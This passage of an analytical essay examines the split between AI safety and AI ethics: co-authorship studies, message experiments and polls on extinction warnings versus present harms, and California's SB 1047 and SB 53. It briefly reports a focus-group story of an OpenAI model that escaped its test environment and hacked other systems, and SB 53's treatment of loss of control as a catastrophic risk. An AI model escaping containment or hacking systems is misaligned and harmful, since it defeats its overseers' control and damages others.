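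Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 45 people, were on 58% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88%. (The abstract attributes the second figure to 5% of papers, but the analysis counted authors.) A few very well-connected people hold most of this network together, whichever field they belong to. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% were still on 86% of the chains, so the 88% figure is not evidence that the link between the two fields is unusually fragile.

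The share of safety–ethics pairs connected by chains of up to five steps is better evidence of a divide. It is 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random, so the gap is not enormous.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers say rather than who wrote them. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely to attack the other side's position outright (1.5% against 0.3%). Safety papers were more likely to try to combine the two fields' concerns (2.1% against 1.2%). These last four percentages represent a few dozen papers. When researchers engage with the other side, they often discuss whose values an AI should follow. None of the 59 papers that combined the fields dealt with making models robust against attack.

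Researchers seem less divided than their papers. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them, mainly to find out why the field does so little research with human subjects. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than anyone else. But researchers from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious four risks were, and rated biased decisions and human extinction among the more serious. One interviewee said of the two fields that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same".

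Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so they probably missed the people who most dislike each other. Even there, one interviewee felt safety dominated because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another said attempts to bridge the two groups "didn't quite work this year".

### The case for leaving them apart

This doesn't mean that the fields should merge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour working together on shared problems, but they warn that a forced synthesis could dilute both lines of research, and they think open confrontation is sometimes useful. Critics can ask whose evidence counts and who decided that, but they may be more reluctant to ask if their next grant depends on the people they would be questioning.

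Bo and colleagues worry that top-down unification could lead to gatekeeping, with one field deciding which methods count as real research. They also coin the term "human-washing" for adding a token study of human subjects to make technical work look more valid. One of their interviewees wanted a structured way to approach differences, but didn't expect fields to "flatten their differences completely".

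The best argument for some cooperation is that one field's safeguards can interfere with the other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite findings that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups, and that it is harder to make a model both robust and private than just one of the two. Hardly anyone in either field studies such conflicts, although this research is needed.

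### What they could share

Academics had been suggesting ways to close the gap for years before the letter. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He thought they should stop fighting each other and unite as "societalists", who care how AI affects society, against "intellectualists", who build AI for its own sake. Together they could persuade more AI researchers to care about society, do technical research that makes any AI more beneficial, and improve policy.

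Baum expected that talking about near-term AI would often be useful, because policymakers want to hear about it. He also found the quarrel ironic, because the principle that all lives count equally leads some people to fight racial bias and others to neglect it for the sake of the far larger number of people who may live in the future.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division into two camps a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between near-term and long-term concerns. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) proposed a clearer vocabulary for the two sides to share. It splits "near-term" and "long-term" into four separate dimensions, including how advanced the AI is and how far off its effects are. For example, neither label fits a researcher who studies how today's recommendation algorithms might weaken democracy over thirty years, because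 the technology is current but the harm is distant. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, the labels also make it harder for each community to spot relevant work by the other.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas propose that the two sides support the same policies without having to agree on the reasons for them. They borrow this idea from law, where it is called an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, one legislator may vote to ban a pesticide to save fish and another to protect farm workers, and their different reasons don't make the ban less effective.

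This proposal would have been the most useful of these in March 2023. The two sides already agreed on liability and on labelling synthetic media, so they could have asked for both in one page that didn't mention digital minds. Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, later drew up a longer list of similar proposals with Arnold in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024). The list includes more AI expertise in government, better ways to measure what AI can do, independent auditors, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure rules and clear liability.

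None of this is a pause, so people who thought the labs might soon build something uncontrollable would have had to leave out the one demand they believed matched the danger. Soares has much the same worry about emphasizing lesser risks. But the pause didn't happen anyway, and a regulator with expertise and the power to demand audits would be better placed to order a pause later.

A more political proposal is for the AI ethics and AI safety camps to unite against a common opponent. On this view, it hardly matters whether AI only parrots text or is close to superintelligence, because either way a few powerful companies are imposing risks on everyone else without their consent. Both camps should therefore want to slow those companies down, deflate their hype and expose them to public scrutiny.

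That would make a good basis for a campaign, but the two sides agree on less than it seems. Someone who fears superintelligence would fear it just as much if an accountable government built it. The two sides also mean different things by "hype". To many people in AI ethics, it means the claim that AI will soon be extremely powerful, and that claim is why many people in AI safety are worried.

### What the split cost

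Some of the losses are documented. The Institute failed to win over four researchers whose work it had cited, and their objections became a separate news story. Its main demand also failed. Roytburg and Miller observe that the largest companies have kept advancing towards AGI despite repeated open letters.

The split didn't necessarily cause the pause to fail. The Institute itself thought the labs might like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and it's hard to see how four more signatures would have relieved that pressure. The letter also helped AI ethics a little, despite the quarrel. By the Institute's account, the UN agency UNESCO used the letter to urge governments to move faster on its own principles for ethical AI.

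Arnold and Toner make the strongest claim about the political harm from the split. They write that by attacking each other, the two camps were "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists". As evidence, they note that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills and made little progress on them, while industry's arguments gained influence.

They may be right, but they don't identify a bill that failed because the two camps were divided. They also admit that regulating AI over industry's objections was always going to be difficult, so the camps might have lost to the same lobbyists even if they had worked together. To show that the split made catastrophe more likely, someone would have to find a measure that would have reduced the danger but failed because one camp didn't support it.

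Roytburg and Miller suggest that the research divide has spread into policy. In their view, the International AI Safety Report concentrates on technical control and extinction and largely neglects bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics ignore long-term catastrophe. If they are right, the difference might only reflect what each body set out to do. And as Bo and colleagues point out, the safety report does call for better records of the harm from deepfakes, which is not an extinction risk.

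Separate research fields are weak evidence of political failure. Heart specialists and lung specialists rarely write papers together, but they can both support a tax on cigarettes. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter jointly with Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI and civil rights. It called for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. By 2026 much broader alliances had formed, even though the researchers had not reconciled first.

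## Experiments and polls: do warnings of extinction and concern for present harms compete?

Many people who objected to the pause letter in 2023 thought that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. A testable version of this claim is that more talk of extinction leads to less concern about current harms, or less action on them, than there would otherwise have been.

Warnings of extinction could draw political action away from present harms without reducing public concern about them. Voters might worry about deepfakes as much as ever while a parliamentary committee spends its whole year on superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses articles, blog posts and interviews to reconstruct the claim that these warnings distract from present harms. In that version, which is mostly about institutions, talk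 of extinction supposedly attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and that the boom then made more people worry about extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, but anyone who blames the boom on warnings of extinction still has to account for ChatGPT's effect on investment.

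The instrumental reply depends on an effect in the opposite direction, in which concern about present harms makes people more willing to support rules meant to prevent catastrophe.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about current harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics.

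In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved people's average ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. (Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 in advance.)

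| What people rated | February: 3,000 in the US | May: 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | June: 4,800 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing current harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of current harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of current harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

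The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and didn't reliably make them less worried about current harms. The only sign of distraction was the May result for impact, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in June with a larger sample. For June, the range implied by the reported p-value runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. The studies also differed in design, since each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind in May and all of the statements in June.

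Participants thought current harms were more likely than catastrophe but rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if catastrophe means the end of humanity. Perhaps a ten-point scale is too narrow to capture the difference, or perhaps few people make the comparison that doom-conditional reasoning depends on.

An important limit of the experiments is that participants could rate everything highly, while a minister with time for one bill has to choose. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes and sign a petition, but the main article doesn't give those results. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept the experiments as evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals from present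 harms, but think they leave open how the warnings affect agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments in support of its title, but the data mostly suggest that the two worries don't compete, rather than that each increases the other. In February, extinction headlines raised ratings for current harms, but in June the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present problems.

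A much smaller survey, a course project with 82 respondents, varied the order of its questions to test for effects in both directions. People who answered questions about AI safety first were more supportive of policies against AI bias (coefficient 0.23). Asking about bias first had no significant effect on views about safety. Neither order reduced concern about the other subject, and people who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other.

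This result is weak evidence. The survey covered three measures (how serious the problem seemed, support for policy and support for research funding) in two directions. With six independent comparisons, there is about a one in four chance that at least one looks significant by luck. The sample of 82 people is also too small to detect a modest effect, so the survey can't show that thinking about bias does nothing for AI safety.

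### Laws, searches and grants

Evidence about institutions is harder to interpret, because we can't know what they would have done in 2023 without the extinction warnings. The policy response to current harms that year was mostly encouraging. President Biden's executive order on AI came out in October, after months of publicity about extinction, and dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights.

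The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is the best evidence on the other side. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The government said it was not playing down current harms, but thought existing international processes and national policies could handle them better. That division of work is reasonable, provided somebody does address the current harms.

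Google searches for the best-known AI ethics advocates and organisations were also about as common after the wave of extinction warnings as before, or more so. An AI governance researcher used a model to try to separate the effect of the warnings from that of general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

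Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, two prominent critics of extinction warnings, gained Twitter followers faster around the same time. This may not reflect greater concern about current harms, since people could have followed them to watch the argument.

Funding for work on current harms also continued. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants to AI ethics groups in 2023, and in November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of this funding before the warnings began.

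This evidence shows that current harms gained attention in absolute terms, in a year when ChatGPT drew attention to everything about AI. They might have gained more if nobody had mentioned extinction. The researcher who modelled the searches works closer to AI safety than to AI ethics and considered each kind of evidence weak by itself. Still, the evidence makes it hard to believe the most severe version of the distraction claim, that talk of extinction deprives AI ethics of money and attention within months.

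### Do present harms help the case against catastrophe?

Several groups have tested which harms make people want to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and repeatedly showed respondents four at a time. Respondents picked the most and least compelling while thinking about actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

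Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They recommend mobilising people around jobs and children instead, which they think would create political demand for measures against AI risks in general.

Their survey doesn't test that last step. Someone who signs a petition about children and chatbots may have no opinion on testing for catastrophic risks, and respondents didn't have to give one. The method also always ranks some theme last, even if every message would have some effect on people.

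Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, found a similar pattern in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. Participants read about one kind of harm and then reported how willing they were to act. On the Lab's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

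According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, other research by the Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Lab's earlier funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between being concerned about AI and taking part in any campaign.

Warnings of extinction may do badly partly because of how campaigners describe it. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those with statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. Campaigners can name a child harmed by a chatbot and show a photograph, but to describe extinction this way they would need an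 example that can stand in for it.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing what the instrumental reply depends on. In July and August 2026, groups of conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions moment by moment as they listened to a script. The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with six proposed policies. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch".

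In the July round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including Hugging Face's. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer sounded like scaremongering to them.

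So starting with present harms didn't earn the script enough credibility to introduce catastrophic risks, as Engagious had expected it would. People also needed an example of AI already behaving dangerously. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues think that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

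In the July round, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner may not need to persuade anyone about extinction to win support for testing. But everybody had heard about present harms before the policies, so it's unclear whether they would have supported the policies without that introduction. The document doesn't give the number of participants, name a sponsor or describe a comparison group. Engagious also changed several parts of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not fully explain the difference between their results.

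Extinction warnings can also win support without any appeal to present harms. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, every kind of emotional appeal about AI's existential risks increased support for regulation. Frightening appeals raised people's sense of danger most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, while hopeful appeals most increased support for regulation in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. There was no control group, and the audience wasn't typical, since they had chosen to attend and their median estimate was already 50%. But the people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most, which suggests that newcomers can take in such a message.

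Testing whether talking about present harms builds support for preventing catastrophe would require randomly assigning people to a message about present harms, one about catastrophe, both or neither, and then asking about a rule that serves only to prevent catastrophe. None of these message tests did that. They support using present harms to get people's attention, but they provide little evidence about whether people will then give any of that attention to extinction.

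### What people tell pollsters

Polls on AI risk produce very different numbers depending on the question. In *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked people in Britain to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without giving them a list. Only 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Yet in a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 61% of Americans agreed that AI poses risks to humanity. The polls covered different countries, but the bigger difference is that Reuters and Ipsos mentioned AI in the question.

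Even a single slide can contain poll results that support opposing sides. In a January survey of 8,559 people, reported in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 69% said an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful rather than mostly beneficial. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, complains that Blue Rose leads with this "science-fiction hypothetical" and buries a more balanced result, in which 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic. But the result next to it on the slide shows that only 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, while 39% were pessimistic.

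Some of the highest support for AI rules comes from the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The Institute published the poll alongside a declaration whose principles the questions tested. Respondents chose between pairs of statements. In the main pair, the first statement called for keeping humans in charge of AI, protecting children and privacy, and making companies answer for harm. The second called for fast progress, few heavy rules, and safety through engineering and real-world testing. 80% preferred the first and 10% the second. Neither statement matched the views of someone who wanted strong protection for children but fast progress on everything else.

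The poll's more specific questions are more useful. In them, 83% of voters supported requiring that people be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly, and 77% supported banning the exploitation of children through emotional attachment to AI. 69% supported banning superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, while 9% opposed this. Rules about control therefore seem to be about as popular as rules about children when voters consider each rule separately. The message tests show a gap because they measure which subject would get people to act.

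Americans also distrust the people building AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies and 91% wanted safety guardrails, though the article doesn't give the sample or the exact questions. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

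This distrust helps the case for regulation, but it makes warnings from those leaders less persuasive, as Engagious found with conservatives. A movement that relies on chief executives to warn that AI could kill everyone depends on credibility that most of them don't have. Public trust therefore matters even for a campaign that talks only about extinction.

### Why support may not become law

People can support a rule without caring much whether it passes. In the Seismic survey, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Blue Rose found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in January 2026, although it had gained more importance than any other issue over the previous year. A voter who wants AI testing but cares more about rent will forgive a senator who votes against testing and promises cheaper housing.

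Agreement in principle can also disappear when somebody proposes a law. The conservatives in Engagious's groups accepted particular measures but disliked "more regulation" as an idea because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or governments to enforce them badly. An opponent of a testing bill could attack the agency that would do the testing without having to defend untested AI.

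Public opinion also has to compete with organised interests. A study of nearly 1,800 US policy questions over two decades found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on government policy. The British public and government have also differed on AI. *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported a poll in which the public wanted far stricter rules than the government did. A year later, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, which included a survey of 2,774 British adults, again found overwhelming support for more active regulation.

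Lobbyists have less of an advantage when enough voters care about an issue to act on it, and local harms seem more likely than warnings of extinction to get voters to act. The London protest that Transformer covered in early 2026 was Britain's largest against AI so far, and drew an estimated 300 people at its peak. In a small Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre, and the project did not go ahead. Unlike the people marching against superintelligence, the petitioners had a specific decision to oppose and a local body that could stop it.

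Extinction warnings may work better on politicians than on the public. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, persuaded 125 British parliamentarians to sign a statement in sixteen months, with about three full-time policy advisers in Britain. The statement recognised the risk of extinction from AI and called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A politician risks little by signing a statement, and a government that wants to pass such a law will still need votes. But ControlAI got this far by talking about extinction directly, so a message that does badly in a public survey may still work with other audiences.

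Some people in AI policy think mass support could make things worse. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, warns that safety advocates who try to mobilise the public are creating political forces they can't control. The message tests give some reason to share this worry, since people who join a campaign because of jobs or children may be content with a law that deals only with those issues.

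## Two California bills: the 2024 veto and the 2025 law

California's legislature passed a bill about catastrophic AI risks in 2024 and another in 2025, both written by state senator Scott Wiener. Both had support from groups that mostly campaign on jobs, children or discrimination. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

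### What the bills required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Before training a model, they would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check whether their customers planned to train a model covered by the bill.

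SB 53 has the same computing threshold, but most of its duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model has escaped its developer's control. The law doesn't set a safety standard that the framework must meet.

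| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care | Whatever the developer promises in its framework |
| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger |
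| Largest civil penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |

If a model took $200 million of computing to train, the penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. But the state could have sought these penalties only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to publish its framework or makes misleading claims about it, even if nobody gets hurt. However, each fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

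The definition of a reportable incident also changed a lot. Suppose thieves copy a model that could help them make a virus. SB 1047 would have given the developer 72 hours to report the theft, because it increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, and by then a warning would be much less useful.

### A broad coalition and a veto

SB 1047 had support from groups focused on extinction risk and groups focused on present-day harms, an alliance that the 2023 pause letter lacked. One of its three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit that works on extinction risk. Another was Encode Justice, which Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager in 2020 to fight a California ballot measure. The measure would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that predicted whether defendants would commit another crime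 or miss their trial. Voters rejected it, and the group, now called Encode, later took up catastrophic risks as well.

The remaining sponsor, Economic Security California Action, was more concerned about who holds power. Its director, Teri Olle, objected to Big Tech's "outsized influence and unchecked power" in a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, and said the public should decide how technology benefits society. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible, since it also covered bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. The bill's supporters were doing what Stix and Maas had recommended in 2021, with each group backing a shared policy for its own reasons.

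More than 120 actors and producers also asked Newsom to sign the bill, as did the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and a leading feminist group, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. In their letter, quoted in Government Technology, they thanked Newsom for signing laws the week before that gave actors more control over digital copies of themselves, and described SB 1047 as "about protecting everyone".

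Those earlier laws may have weakened the performers' position. Newsom had already given them what they most wanted, so he risked little by disappointing them over SB 1047. The parents' group in the earlier example could insist on a single bill, but California's performers and safety advocates had separate bills, and Newsom signed the performers' bills and vetoed the safety advocates' bill.

Opponents of SB 1047 included OpenAI, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi. The Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024), dismissed the bill as based on "science fiction fantasies". The bill's supporters had openly voiced concern about extinction. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opened with a warning from current and former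 AI company employees about "human extinction" and called the bill a "strong framework for effective oversight".

Wiener had already softened the bill. The first version would have required developers to determine that a model "lacks hazardous capabilities", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*. The June 2024 version still created a state division to accredit auditors and required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The final version dropped the division and required only reasonable care. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Trade groups remained opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote in CalChamber's *Floor Alert*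 (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this might give people "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, and argued that any rules should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

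Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Hoes and Gilardi found that worry about catastrophe doesn't reduce people's worry about present harms, but a governor can still use action on present harms to defend a veto. I don't think this contrast proves the other bills caused the veto, though they did make it easier to explain.

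### The working group

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group on the most advanced models. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, the Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had criticized SB 1047 in *Fortune* in August 2024, arguing that it would hurt academic and open-source research. The contributors included Deborah Raji, whose audits had found racial and gender bias in commercial face-analysis software.

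The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and asked for comments through an online form with five questions, according to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. It published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June.

This process was more open than the one the Future of Life Institute had used for the pause letter, because critics could comment before the text was final. It was still fairly narrow, because Newsom chose the leaders, all from prominent research institutions, and an online form mostly attracts people who already follow AI policy. If the group gained legitimacy, it was mainly among experts, companies and lobbyists.

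Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and he expanded it after the report came out. In MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, he presents the larger bill as a way to "boost trust in AI" and support the industry as well as reduce risks. The report didn't endorse any particular bill, but the sponsors' letter in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) traces four parts of SB 53 to it:

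- Developers publish how they manage severe risks.
- They publish the results of tests they run before releasing a model.
- They must report serious incidents, while members of the public may do so.
- Whistleblowers get protection for reporting some dangers even if nobody has broken a law.

Wiener didn't follow all of the group's advice. Its members had warned against thresholds based on a company's size, arguing that small firms such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can also build powerful models. SB 53 has a revenue threshold anyway. The Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups quoted the group's warning in their letter against the bill.

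Supporters and opponents were now citing the same document, which is some evidence that the working group had given them common ground, although lobbyists may cite any authority that supports their position. The Chamber, which had said in 2024 that the whole approach was broken, asked for specific changes in 2025 and thanked Wiener for those he had already made.

### What changed before the signature

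Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. The list of supporters in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) includes the California Federation of Labor Unions and Mothers Against Media Addiction, as well as Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. SAG-AFTRA isn't on the list. Anthropic supported SB 53 without the doubts it had about SB 1047.

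SB 53 contains nothing on these allies' own issues, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and automated firing. It does give unions three of the fourteen seats on a body that would plan a public computing cluster for researchers, and ethicists and consumer advocates share another three. That body will exist only if legislators fund it. Soares fears that broad alliances dilute the message about extinction, and Leicht fears that safety advocates can't control the forces they mobilise. Neither problem is obvious in the text of SB 53, which treats loss of control as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

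The dilution came from the other direction. The same committee had passed an earlier version 10–0. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators then made these changes, among others:

- They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds a dangerous flaw has no protection under the law.
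- They took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). The committee, which had praised SB 1047 as a strong framework, described SB 53 as "very light-touch".

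In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), the governor called the working group's report "a roadmap" and noted that the country had no comprehensive federal AI policy. The press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), repeatedly mentions public trust and never mentions extinction. It includes a joint statement by the working group's three leaders that the law moves towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report. Li, a prominent critic of the first bill, had publicly welcomed the second.

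### Why the second bill succeeded

A wider coalition is a weak explanation for why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not. Unions, feminists and film stars supported SB 1047, and the legislature passed both bills comfortably. The Senate approved SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The coalition may have been necessary to get either bill that far, and it gave Wiener allies who were willing to try again after the veto. But it can't account for much of the difference in outcome, because both bills reached Newsom, who vetoed the first and signed the second.

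The lack of federal action doesn't explain much either, since Congress hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024 or 2025. But Newsom expected less from Washington by 2025. His veto message had cited guidance the US AI Safety Institute was developing. A year later, his office wrote of the federal government's "failure" to enact sensible AI policy, and an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws had recently failed. This gave him another reason to sign a bill, but no reason to prefer one kind of bill to another.

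It is harder to separate the effect of the better process from that of the weaker duties. If the process had mattered most, we would expect SB 53 to answer the objections in the veto message. It answers one, because it draws on an expert report. But it still applies only to the largest models and mostly ignores how people use them. Wiener even made the bill more open to the complaint that small developers can be dangerous, because he added a revenue threshold.

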